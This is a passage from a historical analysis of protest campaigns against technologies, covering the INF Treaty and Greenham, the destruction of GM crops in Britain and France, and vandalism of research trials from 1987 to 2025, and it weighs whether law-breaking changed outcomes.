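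The timing suggests that Gorbachev was crucial. His predecessors had faced the same Pershings and larger demonstrations, and had rejected the zero option. Savranskaya and Blanton show that Soviet planners had doubted since the 1970s that anyone could win a nuclear war in Europe. Official doctrine required an advance of 150 kilometres a day, but the planners' studies found that troops could not manage even 50 on a radioactive battlefield and that most would die. Gorbachev was the first leader to act on such doubts. He even gave up the Oka over his generals' objections, although the new missile had been tested to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum range.

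At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted the removal of the missiles from Europe, but only if Reagan also limited his planned space-based missile defence. In February 1987 he broke the deadlock by dropping this condition. Wittner quotes notes of a Politburo meeting in which Gorbachev called the move a response to "the state of public opinion around the world".

Savranskaya and Blanton give more weight to a memorandum from Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev. Yakovlev argued that Reagan's time was running out and the Republican right was strong, so Gorbachev needed a missile treaty quickly if he hoped to sign a larger one on long-range weapons. Soviet scientists had also persuaded Gorbachev that the space defence was unlikely to work. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, a record of the Politburo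 meeting on 26 February, shows Gorbachev complaining that the talks were coming to a dead end.

These motives are compatible, and the explanations partly depend on each other. Protest helped to get the zero option proposed and keep it in the negotiations, the Pershings gave Moscow a reason to want it, and Gorbachev was willing to accept it. The evidence on the INF Treaty does not support giving protest the largest share of the credit, although Wittner concludes that modern nuclear disarmament has come primarily from citizens' campaigns.

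### No licence to refuse

It gives even less reason to credit the law-breaking. The officials Wittner quotes talk about demonstrations, elections, parliaments and nervous allies, and none mentions Greenham. The government the women confronted every day never gave way, and it disliked the treaty when it came. The camp may have had an indirect effect, since it became famous abroad, inspired other peace camps and kept the missiles in the news after the big marches ended.

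The protesters also lacked the help from officials that opponents of reactors had. A county could leave the Shoreham reactor without an evacuation plan, but Newbury's council had no say over the missiles, and it used its powers against the camp. Meyer observes that American state and local officials have no means of changing nuclear weapons policy either, while judges and members of Congress usually have only indirect influence. National parliaments came closest to being able to block the weapons. The Dutch parliament caused a delay, and Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 long-range MX missiles that Reagan wanted.

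Delay did not threaten to bankrupt the government, and cruise missiles had no ordinary customers who could stop buying them. NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* argues, however, that historians have overlooked boycotts and divestment. It notes that cities and counties were increasingly targeting weapons companies in the years before the treaty, when the large demonstrations had faded. The timing fits this argument, but a manufacturer that lost a city's business could still sell to the Pentagon.

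Above all, a rival state had to agree. If Britain had refused the missiles, the SS-20s would have remained, and governments can make the same argument about rivalry over AI. Protesters had little chance of putting similar pressure on Moscow. An independent peace group formed there in 1982 with eleven members, and the authorities harassed and imprisoned activists. The Soviet government encouraged the Western protests, which made it easier for Western governments to dismiss them as propaganda. Kaldor's movement tried to answer this by opposing both sides' missiles, and so it was asking for a deal that both governments could eventually sign.

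The treaty lasted until August 2019. According to Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, the United States had complained publicly since 2014 that Russia was developing a missile that broke it. By 2019, the fences at Greenham had been down for almost two decades and the airbase was common land again.

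## Genetically modified crops in Britain and France: destroyed fields, supermarkets and bans

Companies had to sell genetically modified food to shoppers, which gave its opponents a means of pressure that the women at Greenham never had. In the late 1990s British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products, and European governments stopped approving new modified crops. At the same time, protesters in Britain and France pulled up modified plants, some in daylight under their own names and others secretly at night. British farmers never grew modified crops commercially, and French farmers stopped growing them in 2008. It is much less clear that destroying the crops changed either country's decisions.

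### New crops and mad cows

In 1996 American farmers harvested their first large crop of soybeans that the chemical company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt maize, also new, carried a gene from a soil bacterium that made it produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Farmers adopted both quickly. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018) puts the world's area of modified crops at 1.7 million hectares in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999. But shoppers noticed no benefit, so they had little reason to accept even a small risk.

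On 6 November 1996 Greenpeace blocked a ship at Antwerp carrying the first genetically modified soya for sale in Europe. In *Les mobilisations autour des OGM en France, une histoire politique (1987-2008)*, Bernard de Raymond (2010) treats this as the moment when an argument among scientists became a public one. American exporters refused to keep modified soya separate from other soya, and soya goes into so many processed foods that shoppers could hardly avoid it. French supermarket chains immediately said they would refuse modified food until they had a guarantee of proper labelling.

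By then bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had badly damaged trust in food regulators. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably given people a new and fatal brain disease.

Modified soya had nothing to do with sick cattle, but its makers and regulators gave the same kind of assurance, that nobody had found evidence of harm. Mohorčich quotes a woman in north London who said in 1996, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." The French newspaper Libération ran the headline "Alerte au soja fou" ("mad soya alert").

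BSE was thus a trigger event for a technology that had not caused it, but it did not affect British shoppers immediately. In the summer after the announcement, tins of tomato paste labelled "genetically altered" outsold every rival in Britain. Surveys found that a third of British people opposed modified food in 1996 and just over half in 1999. BSE seems to have made people readier to believe the many warnings that came later. In August 1998 the researcher Arpad Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed his rats. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, found serious flaws in his work, but by then newspapers had covered the story heavily for weeks.

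### Pulling up plants by day and by night

Most British activists who pulled up genetically modified crops came from the mid-1990s campaigns against new roads, where they had learned to occupy sites and damage equipment. They belonged to Earth First!, a network without formal members or leaders. *Having Your Day in Court*, Doherty and Hayes's comparison of the British and French campaigns, found that the British activists usually worked at night, when they could destroy more plants with little risk of arrest.

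Some of them preferred to act openly. In 1998 a group that included veterans of the peace movement founded genetiX snowball, named after a series of steadily growing protests in the 1980s at which police had arrested hundreds of people. Participants wrote to farmers in advance, went in daylight, pulled up no more than 100 plants each and left a statement of their reasons. They wanted the government to stop all testing and growing of modified crops for five years. In its handbook, the group also asked each participant to invite at least two others.

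The first action took place in Oxfordshire on 4 July 1998. According to Earth First! Action Update's *Genetix Snowball* (1998), five women uprooted 200 plants before the police arrested them. The women asked the Environment Agency to collect the plants as hazardous waste, and the police released them without charge. The group expected to hold two rounds a month. If each participant had brought two newcomers to the next round, 1,280 people would have attended the ninth, about four months after the first.

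To prevent this, Monsanto won an injunction ordering the five women and their press officer to keep away from its crops. According to Statewatch's report *UK*, the order also made the six liable for damage by other "members" of a campaign that had no membership. In April 1999 a judge refused to make the order permanent because the protesters might have a defence, as FWi's *Monsanto loses GM court case* (1999) reports. The Court of Appeal granted Monsanto a permanent injunction that November.

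Activists who destroyed crops at night thought the snowball was a waste of effort. One of them told Doherty and Hayes that about ten activists had spent more than a year pulling up a couple of hundred plants, when they could have destroyed thousands in secret. The court cases had also scared off potential recruits who could have lost their houses. Jo Hamilton, one of the women arrested in Oxfordshire, thought both methods had a place. She told Hot Press, in *The snowball effect*, that night raids were meant to stop the experiments, while the snowball tried to get more people involved. But few people joined, and the group took its last action in 1999.

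The snowball fitted Rawls's definition of civil disobedience better than most technology protests did, but not completely. Its members accepted arrest because a trial would give them a platform. They felt answerable to their own consciences and did not concede that the state had a right to punish them.

Greenpeace carried out Britain's best known crop destruction on 26 July 1999, when Lord Melchett, its British director, led volunteers into a trial field at Lyng in Norfolk. They cut down part of a crop of modified maize and sealed it in bags. Juries later acquitted all 28 defendants, as FWi's *GM campaigners cleared of damage* (2000) reports. The supermarkets, however, had decided their position on modified food before the action at Lyng.

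### Why the supermarkets gave way

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would stop using genetically modified ingredients in its own-brand products. By the summer of 1999 nearly all the large British chains had followed, along with major manufacturers and retailers elsewhere in Europe. The campaigners who had pressed them mostly used leaflets, letters and the press, and broke no law.

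The sociologist Rachel Schurman explains this quick success by the structure of the food industry in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (2004). She argues that researchers had paid too little attention to how the industries that protesters target work. Monsanto sold seed to farmers, who sold their harvest to traders. The traders supplied food manufacturers, which supplied the shops. Each seller depended on its buyer, so when supermarkets refused modified ingredients, the effects passed back through the supply chain to farmers. Even some farmers outside Europe stopped planting modified seed because they feared losing European customers.

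Supermarkets were powerful enough to impose this change and easy to frighten. After two decades of mergers, a few chains dominated the European market and competed fiercely, often over the quality of their food. They sold products under their own names, and they could buy unmodified ingredients elsewhere, so they lost little by giving way. Monsanto depended on the supermarkets much more than the reverse, and many European food companies found Monsanto arrogant.

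The threat of losing even a few customers might persuade a supermarket to drop modified ingredients. As a rough example, suppose a chain sells £10 billion of goods a year and keeps 25% of that after paying its suppliers. If replacing modified ingredients costs £5 million a year, the chain is better off replacing them if it expects to lose more than one typical customer in 500 by keeping them. A seed company would have to give up the product itself to satisfy the same customers.

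Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, compare the British movement, which effectively closed the country's market to modified food, with the American one, which had negligible impact. American food retailing was less concentrated, so shoppers' complaints had less effect on the rest of the industry. But American companies also gave way when they had a brand at risk. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz dropped modified ingredients in 1999, and farmers gave up a modified potato because restaurant chains worried about campaigns against their fries. Modified maize and soya, which mostly went into animal feed and processed ingredients, still spread across the country.

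Schurman convincingly explains why supermarkets were a good target, but is less convincing about the timing. British supermarkets were already large and competitive in the summer of 1996, when two of them were selling the modified tomato paste. They reversed their policy once they believed their customers had changed their minds.

The supermarkets also did less about uses of modified crops that shoppers could not see. Europe went on importing modified soya for its livestock, and the law did not require a label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. In 2013 Tesco and several other British chains stopped promising that their poultry had eaten only unmodified feed, because such feed had become hard to buy.

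### The farm-scale trials

The British government wanted to know how the crops would affect wildlife before it allowed farmers to grow them commercially, and the industry agreed to wait. The government's farm-scale trials tested herbicide-tolerant maize, beet and two kinds of oilseed rape, each on some 60 to 70 fields. Farmers sowed half of each field with the modified variety and half with an ordinary one, then sprayed each half as they normally would. Researchers counted the weeds, seeds and insects in both. Because the halves had the same soil and weather, any consistent difference probably came from the crop and its weedkiller. The trials did not test whether the food was safe to eat.

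The government published the locations of the fields, and protesters damaged some of them, but too few to prevent a result. In October 2003 the researchers reported that the modified beet and spring rape had fewer bees or butterflies than the ordinary crops, fewer weeds, and fewer weed seeds, many of which farmland birds eat. The modified maize had more weeds and insects than ordinary maize. But most of the ordinary maize had been treated with atrazine or a similar weedkiller, which the European Union was about to ban, and this made the modified crop look better by comparison.

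In March 2004 the British government gave conditional approval to one variety of genetically modified maize. Its owner, Bayer, withdrew it three weeks later, saying the conditions and delays would make it uneconomic. Some of the world's largest firms had cut their investment in agriculture or sold their agricultural divisions in the late 1990s, according to the publisher's summary of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*.

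Monsanto had argued all along that crop destruction kept the public from learning the facts. When it won its injunction in 1999, a spokesman said the protesters were "depriving us all of the answers", as FWi's *Monsanto wins ban on GenetiX Snowball* (1999) reports. For beet and rape, the trial results harmed the industry more than the destroyed fields did. If protesters had wrecked enough of the trials, the government would have lost its best scientific reason for keeping those crops out.

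### The European moratorium

A company needed a single EU-wide approval before it could sell or plant a modified crop. Any member state could object or request more evidence about risks. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were willing to do so, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied them with scientific papers and experts. One activist recalled that the companies' applications were sketchy and so easy to criticise. Mohorčich describes how these requests had halted the approval system by 1998.

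In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules on labelling and tracing modified food. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to deny any proposal the required majority. This de facto moratorium lasted until 19 May 2004, when the European Commission allowed the sale of a modified sweetcorn. By then new rules required a label on food with more than 0.9% modified content.

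Opponents therefore had many possible veto points and needed only a few sympathetic governments to use them. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* (2007) called the halt a rare achievement for consumer and environmental groups. It attributed the halt to peculiar circumstances and predicted that changes in world farm markets would make it harder to repeat.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, although the moratorium was clearly about to end. Bernard de Raymond suspects the American government wanted to discourage other countries from copying Europe's labelling rules. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the European Union had caused "undue delay" and that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe. The ruling changed little because the European Union had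 already resumed approvals.

### From Nérac to the volunteer reapers

In France, farmers led the protests. The Confédération paysanne, a left-wing farmers' union, objected that modified seed would make farmers dependent on a few companies. On 8 January 1998, six weeks after the government had authorised modified maize, about a hundred of the union's members spoiled a stock of the seed at a factory in Nérac. Three of them went on trial. The union used a newspaper notice to invite supporters to turn the case into a trial of the government's decision to authorise the crop.

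Two environmental groups challenged the same decision in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The court suspended the authorisation later that year, and the government then banned the sale of modified maize grown in 1998. The lawsuit did more to stop that crop than the raid on the seed, although both kept the subject in the news.

The campaign grew in the summer of 2001. José Bové, a sheep farmer and the union's best-known member, threatened civil disobedience unless the government destroyed every trial plot by 12 August. Protesters then destroyed trial crops across the country. The number of experimental plots fell from 107 to 61, and the government organised a public debate on outdoor trials. Bernard de Raymond regards this as a success. Companies needed field trials to get new crops approved, so destroying the trials could delay approval. But the moratorium had also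 given companies less reason to test crops they could not sell, and the number of trials across Europe fell by almost four fifths between 1997 and 2002.

Bové went to prison in 2002 and again in 2003 for an earlier attack on a public research greenhouse. The campaign relied too heavily on a few people, and compensation claims could have bankrupted the union. In August 2003, at a large gathering on the Larzac plateau in southern France, Jean-Baptiste Libouban of the Gandhi-inspired Community of the Ark suggested opening crop destruction to everyone. *Qui sont les Faucheurs volontaires ?* (2014), published by Inf'OGM, a French website critical of modified crops, says the aim was to show that opposition went beyond a few farmers.

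Members called themselves Faucheurs volontaires, or "volunteer reapers". They signed a charter that required them to act in daylight with their faces uncovered, carry identity cards and accept responsibility for their actions. More than 7,000 people had signed by July 2008, according to *Faucheurs : “voyous” ou lanceurs d’alerte ?* (Noisette, 2008). The campaign deliberately had no legal status, so companies could sue individuals but not an organisation. This protected the union, although individual reapers still risked large claims, as the six snowball defendants had.

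Prosecutors preferred to charge a few leaders, so the reapers tried to get arrested as a group. When police arrested nine of them at Menville, near Toulouse, in July 2004, another 222 said they were equally responsible. Unlike most British activists, they accepted that the state could judge them, and they saw themselves as citizens reminding it of its duty. Bové told a conference that October, "If we can't work within the law, we will have to work outside it." Times Higher Education's *Politicians, professors and protesters target sustainable, GM-free agriculture* (2004) also notes that the heads of French research bodies condemned the campaign.

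The reapers' charter cited polls in which 70% of French people opposed modified food, and it counted 1,500 communes that had banned the crops. The communes had no clear legal power to do this, but politicians noticed the bans. A former member of France's biotechnology commission told Bernard de Raymond that almost no deputies had attended parliament's hearings in 1998. He thought they began to take the issue seriously when the bans reached their own constituencies.

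### The 2008 suspension of MON810

After the moratorium, French farmers began to plant MON810, a Monsanto maize that makes its own insecticide and that Europe had approved in 1998. They grew very little of it in 2004 and about 22,000 hectares in 2007. Shoppers could do little about this, because most of the maize fed animals and supermarkets did not have to label meat from those animals. The reapers, who had mostly attacked trials, now attacked commercial fields as well. Because the reapers announced their actions in advance, police and angry farmers were often waiting for them, and some activists went back to working at night.

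Nicolas Sarkozy, elected president in 2007, invited environmental groups, farmers, businesses and unions to negotiate a new environmental policy. That autumn he promised to suspend the planting of modified crops that produce insecticide. In January 2008 Bové and other activists went on hunger strike to hold him to it. An expert committee was reviewing MON810 maize at the time, and its chairman, a senator, announced "serious doubts" about the crop. Most of the committee's scientists protested that they had not used those words, but the government suspended the crop anyway.

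That same year, parliament made crop destruction a specific offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the field was a research trial. Noisette reports that Christian Jacob, of the governing party, called the reapers "voyous", or thugs, in a debate that spring. French courts later overturned the ban on MON810 twice, but the government restored it each time, and in 2014 parliament banned the growing of all modified maize.

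### What crop destruction added

The biggest victories in the shops do not seem to have depended on crop destruction. French supermarkets demanded labels in 1996, before anyone had destroyed a field there. The British chain Iceland gave up modified ingredients nearly four months before the first snowball action. The crop destruction at Lyng came after the British supermarkets had changed their policies and a month after the five governments announced the moratorium. However, night raids had begun in Britain in 1997, so they may have helped persuade the chains that waited until 1999.

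Opinion surveys also suggest that crop destruction was not the main reason people turned against modified food. Doherty and Hayes found that Britain and France had by far the most sustained campaigns in Europe, so if these had been the main reason, opposition should have grown most there. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition did rise by about 20 percentage points in both countries, more than in most of Europe. But figures that Mohorčich reproduces show bigger increases in Greece (30 points), Luxembourg (26) and Belgium (25). News of the British and French protests may have affected opinion elsewhere, but opposition could clearly grow without crop destruction nearby.

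Crop destruction may also have worked by keeping modified food in the news. The social psychologist George Gaskell found that European press coverage of the subject increased before public opposition did, and that the amount of coverage seemed to matter more than its tone. If so, even a report that condemned the protesters as vandals could have hurt the industry. Mohorčich doubts that this holds for other technologies. Much of the coverage, however, was about BSE, Pusztai's rats and the supermarkets.

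The strongest evidence that crop destruction worked comes from France between 2004 and 2008. Consumer pressure had little effect on maize grown for animals, but the reapers made the crop risky for farmers to plant. They also created a public conflict that Sarkozy could settle by suspending a single variety. But they were only part of a broad alliance. Inf'OGM's *OGM : 20 ans de mobilisations citoyennes* (2017), which is sympathetic to the reapers, credits the 2008 suspension to environmental and consumer groups, beekeepers and farmers' unions acting together. Austria and Luxembourg had already banned modified maize in 1997 without any comparable campaign of crop destruction.

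The law-breaking did not noticeably damage the wider cause. Opposition in Britain and France grew during the raids, and well-known groups such as Greenpeace took part without losing influence. Protesters were attacking a product that many people already disliked, and only a few farmers and companies bore the losses.

### The law in 2026

Since 2015, European governments have been able to ban farmers from growing an approved modified crop without showing that it is dangerous. Seventeen member states, including France and Germany, used this right within months, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. MON810 is still the only modified crop that European farmers grow, and nearly all of it is grown in Spain.

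The dispute has since moved to gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the Confédération paysanne and its allies won a case at the European Court of Justice, which ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the same law as other modified crops. Inf'OGM reported that about a hundred reapers occupied a site near Lyon belonging to the chemical company BASF in March 2022, partly to protest against herbicide-tolerant rape and sunflowers that they regard as hidden modified crops.

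In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the older law. A plant qualifies if it has only a limited number of changes of a kind that conventional breeding could also produce. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides will remain under the older law, and governments will still be able to ban their cultivation. The new rules include a two-year transition, so the 2018 judgment still applies in 2026.

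England has moved faster. Its Precision Breeding Act of 2023 covers plants with genetic changes that could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding. Since November 2025 companies have been able to apply to sell them under simpler rules, and shops do not have to label the food. Scotland and Wales have not adopted the English rules.

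## Attacks on research trials, from California strawberries in 1987 to Golden Rice

Companies planted many of the trial crops that protesters destroyed in Britain and France. Other trials belonged to universities or public institutes and were often years away from a product that consumers could boycott. A trial plot is small and hard to guard, so a few people can ruin it in a night, but its owners can usually replant it. In the best-documented cases, lawsuits, regulation and technical problems delayed the work far more than the attacks did. But the attacks made research more expensive and may have helped drive some of it out of Europe.

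### Frost, bacteria and strawberries

Water on a leaf can stay liquid several degrees below freezing until something starts an ice crystal, often a protein made by the common bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae*. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues deleted the gene for this protein. They hoped to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on young plants, where they would occupy the space the natural kind would otherwise take. Lindow's laboratory also supplied material to Advanced Genetic Sciences, an Oakland company that called its version Frostban.

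The altered bacterium was missing a gene and had no new ones, but nobody in the United States had yet released a genetically engineered organism outdoors with official permission. Opponents feared that it would spread and have irreversible effects. Some pointed out that the natural bacterium may help rain form. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 federal judge John Sirica blocked Lindow's test because the government had not properly studied its environmental effects.

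The company damaged its own case by injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof before it had permission for any outdoor test. The Environmental Protection Agency fined it $13,000 for this, according to Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014).

By April 1987 the company had its permits and had planted 2,400 strawberry plants in Brentwood, east of San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *Plants Used in UC's Genetic Engineering Test Uprooted* reports that intruders cut through the fence the night before the spraying and pulled up about 2,000 of the plants. The company sprayed the plot the next morning anyway. EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment* dates the spraying to 24 April, shortly after a California judge dismissed the last legal objections.

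Lindow began his own test on potatoes five days later at Tulelake, near the Oregon border. Hundreds of reporters and protesters had gone to Brentwood, but no demonstrators came to Tulelake, according to The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist*. Trespassers later uprooted about half the potatoes. The researchers replanted them and kept watch at night from a van until someone slashed its tyres.

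The lawsuits had delayed the tests for about four years, while the people who cut the fence at Brentwood hardly delayed them. Opposition also faded quickly once the bacteria were outdoors. In December 1987 the company began a second trial in Brentwood, with 17,500 plants, and nobody disrupted it. The groups that had sued paid it little attention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. In April 1988 the company announced that the bacteria had protected its strawberries from frost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988).

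Even so, nobody ever sold ice-minus. Regulators treated it as a pesticide because it was meant to displace a harmful organism, so a seller would have had to pay for a full pesticide registration. Lindow had already spent about $100,000 meeting the requirements for his test alone. Growers could later buy a natural bacterium that also competes with the ice-forming kind and has no engineered genes. A company that chose to sell Frostban instead would have paid more and risked another four years of lawsuits. The uprooted plants can have had little effect on that choice, though the wider controversy probably had some.

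Ice-minus research was always partly commercial. Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024), which reprints an article from the time, notes that private companies had invested heavily in such projects and stood to earn large profits. Protesters at later trials made the same point when scientists told them they were attacking public science.

### The wheat at Rothamsted

In 2012, Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute north of London, planted a trial of wheat modified to give off a chemical that aphids release to warn each other of danger. In the greenhouse, the wheat had repelled aphids and attracted the insects that eat them, so it might have allowed farmers to spray less insecticide.

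A group called Take the Flour Back gave about two months' notice that it would pull up the wheat on 27 May, and wanted its members to answer openly for what they did, much as the genetiX snowball group had done in the 1990s. The notice gave the scientists time to respond. Eight of them published a letter asking the protesters not to destroy years of their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists appeal to cereal killers' reason* (2012), and thousands of people signed a petition in their support. Researchers had seldom argued their case so publicly before an attack.

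The protesters were not persuaded. FarmingUK's *GM wheat debate in depth* reports that they questioned whether the research was really public, because Rothamsted had many industrial partners and only a large company could afford to bring such a wheat to market. A week before the protest, a man broke into the institute and damaged property but did not reach the experiment.

The police did more than the letter to save the wheat. The local council obtained an order that made trespass on the land a crime. On the day of the protest, police and security staff outnumbered the protesters by at least three to one, according to Farmers Weekly's *Anti-GM wheat protest thwarted by police*, and arrested two men. Farming News' *Rothamsted protests contained by large police presence* gives the organisers' count as 400 protesters and the police count as 200. Some of the French volunteer reapers took part.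 The High Court then issued an injunction to protect the field, according to AgroPages' *England High Court injunction to protect GM wheat field trial* (2012).

The protesters failed to destroy any plants, but they made the experiment about four times as expensive. The research cost £732,000, and fencing and other security cost about £2.2 million more.

In 2015 the scientists reported that in the field the wheat had no fewer aphids than ordinary wheat and attracted no more of their enemies. The scientists suspected that the aphids had got used to the alarm signal, because the wheat released it all the time, whereas a frightened aphid releases it in a short burst. If the protesters had destroyed the trial, both sides might still be arguing about a crop that had looked promising in the greenhouse. The finished experiment, like the farm-scale trials of the early 2000s, gave opponents better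 evidence than a ruined one would have.

### Golden Rice in the field and in court

Golden Rice contains genes from maize and a soil bacterium that make its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months, according to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. Because the inventors donated the technology for humanitarian use, and public institutes in the Philippines developed it for local farmers, opponents could not plausibly accuse them of seeking profit. Many argued instead that the rice would open the way for commercial crops, and that poor families needed a better diet rather than a single engineered food.

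In August 2013 several hundred protesters entered a government research station in the Bicol region and tore up a Golden Rice trial shortly before harvest. Their organisers described them as farmers, but supporters of the rice disputed this. The following month, eleven prominent scientists condemned the destruction in an editorial in *Science*, and thousands of others signed a statement protesting against it.

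The attack got worldwide attention but didn't stop the programme, because the developers had other trial sites. Philippine regulators approved the rice as food in 2019 and for planting in 2021. In late 2022 farmers at 17 sites harvested more than 100 tons, most of it for promotion and for households at risk of vitamin A deficiency, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *From potential to progress* (2023). The government's rice institute, PhilRice, hoped Golden Rice would eventually make up a tenth of the national crop.

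A lawsuit later stopped the planting of Golden Rice, which the attack had failed to do. In October 2022 the farmers' network Masipag, Greenpeace and others asked the Supreme Court for a writ of *kalikasan*, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the planting permit on 17 April 2024. Bautista reported that the judges cited the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects of Golden Rice and of a modified eggplant. They blocked both crops until the government agencies could prove them safe and meet all legal requirements.

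Supporters of the rice object that no experiment can provide full certainty. Opponents answer that the environment may not recover from a mistake, so the developer should have to prove safety first. This is a legal disagreement about who bears the burden of proof, and further field trials may not settle it. Philippine farmers grow 741,000 hectares of genetically modified maize, so the country has not turned against the technology as a whole.

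In August 2024 the court modified its ruling but kept the ban on commercial planting, and PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The position in 2026 is less clear, because Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, from June 2026, refers to Supreme Court rulings on Golden Rice but does not explain what they decided. In April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, for commercial planting, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Masipag wants them to suspend the approval.

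### What the delay cost

Supporters of Golden Rice often say that its opponents have caused many deaths. In the best-known estimate, published in 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that a decade of delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone. They also calculated that the delay would be rational only if a government saw approval as costing at least $199 million a year, and they took that figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

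Any such figure depends on how many people would eat the rice and how much of its beta-carotene they would absorb. In 2006 Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated that India lost 2.3 million years of healthy life each year to early deaths and illness caused by vitamin A deficiency. They estimated that Golden Rice would prevent 9% of this loss, or about 200,000 years annually, under pessimistic assumptions about consumption and absorption, and 59%, or about 1.4 million, under optimistic ones.

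Wesseler and Zilberman estimate the benefits at an average of 140,000 years of life annually, below even the pessimistic figure, so their estimate is fairly cautious. Their weaker assumption is that India could have had a useful Golden Rice from the early 2000s if governments had approved it.

The first version of Golden Rice, published in 2000, contained only 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids per gram of rice. In 2005 researchers reported a version with up to 37 micrograms. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that Asian farmers wanted to grow, which takes many seasons. The version the developers first concentrated on yielded less than local rice in the Philippine trials, so they switched to another. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture and development, concluded in a paper first published in 2016 that activists were not the main reason for the delay, because the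 rice was still not ready.

Supporters reply that regulation caused some of these technical problems. Regulators assess each insertion of new genes separately, and repeating the tests for several versions would cost too much. Developers therefore had to choose one version early, and choosing the wrong one delayed them by years. The rules were strict partly because the public distrusted modified crops. This is a reasonable argument that the wider opposition was responsible for part of the delay, but it doesn't show how much.

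The destroyed trial accounts for very little of the delay. The attack ruined one plot for one season, but eight years passed before regulators allowed planting, during which the developers changed versions and assembled their safety data. If the opponents caused a measurable loss of health, the clearest period begins in April 2024, when a court halted planting even though farmers had seed and regulators had given permission. Even then, the loss depends on how many children would have eaten the rice and were not already getting vitamin A from capsules or fortified food. The Philippine science academy complained of unnecessary delay (NAST PHL, 2024), but the people who caused this part of it acted legally, by filing a petition.

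### Italy's gene-edited rice and vines

On 13 May 2024 researchers from the University of Milan planted Italy's first outdoor trial of a gene-edited crop on a farm near Pavia. They had removed small pieces of DNA from a risotto rice to help it resist rice blast, a fungal disease. The plot covered 28 square metres, according to The Sainsbury Laboratory's *Disease-resistant Rice for Risotto* (2024). Italy had recently loosened its rules to allow such trials.

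Somebody cut the plants down on the night of 21 June. The University of Milan (2024) blamed "ecoterroristi", but nobody claimed responsibility. Secret destruction falls well outside the usual definition of civil disobedience. The Italian Rural Association, a group of small farmers that opposed the trial, condemned the attack but maintained that the trial had broken biosafety rules, according to GMWatch's *Italian Rural Association condemns the action*. Even sympathetic groups find an anonymous attack hard to defend, because nobody comes forward to explain it in court.

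Vittoria Brambilla, one of the two scientists in charge, told Seed World that she rescued about 100 of the 400 plants after the attack and saved their seed. (Other reports put the original number at 200.) She also received hundreds of messages of support from people and companies.

In February 2025 intruders destroyed a second Italian trial, of Chardonnay vines near Verona. A company founded by University of Verona researchers had edited the vines to resist downy mildew, a disease that growers usually control with repeated spraying. Despite both attacks, European negotiators agreed in December 2025 to relax the rules on gene-edited plants.

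### Counting destroyed experiments

Marcel Kuntz, a research director at France's national research agency, has compiled the best-known list of attacks on public research. By July 2010 he had found more than 70 in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, according to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010). His 2012 version lists about 80. Most of the experiments attacked were field tests meant to assess safety, even though opponents complain that the crops haven't been tested enough.

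The list leaves out attacks on companies' trials, so it understates the total damage. It also doesn't include the number of trials that were left alone, which we would need to work out the risk of attack. Eighty attacks would mean a serious risk if there were a few hundred public trials, but a smaller one if there were several thousand.

European research on modified crops shrank. Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline* reports that applications for field trials in the European Union fell from 2009 onwards, and also mentions the destruction that scientists had faced for years. Rice Today describes how field tests in France dropped to zero while specialists moved to other subjects, partly through what it calls "self-censorship". In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved its work on modified crops out of Europe, blaming opposition "from the majority of consumers,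 farmers and politicians", as GMWatch's *Biotech's 10 Biggest PR Disasters of 2012* approvingly reports.

BASF's explanation suggests that the lack of a market mattered more than vandalism, and the same may have been true during the European moratorium. France had also lost most of its public funding for applied work. Public researchers who wanted to study ecological effects had no product to sell, so vandalism was probably a bigger part of their problem. In Germany, raiders wrecked university potato trials that were years away from any commercial use. Kerstin Schmidt, who heads the biotechnology company biovativ, said in Discover's *Seeds of Conflict* that the raiders had chosen these trials to weaken German research.

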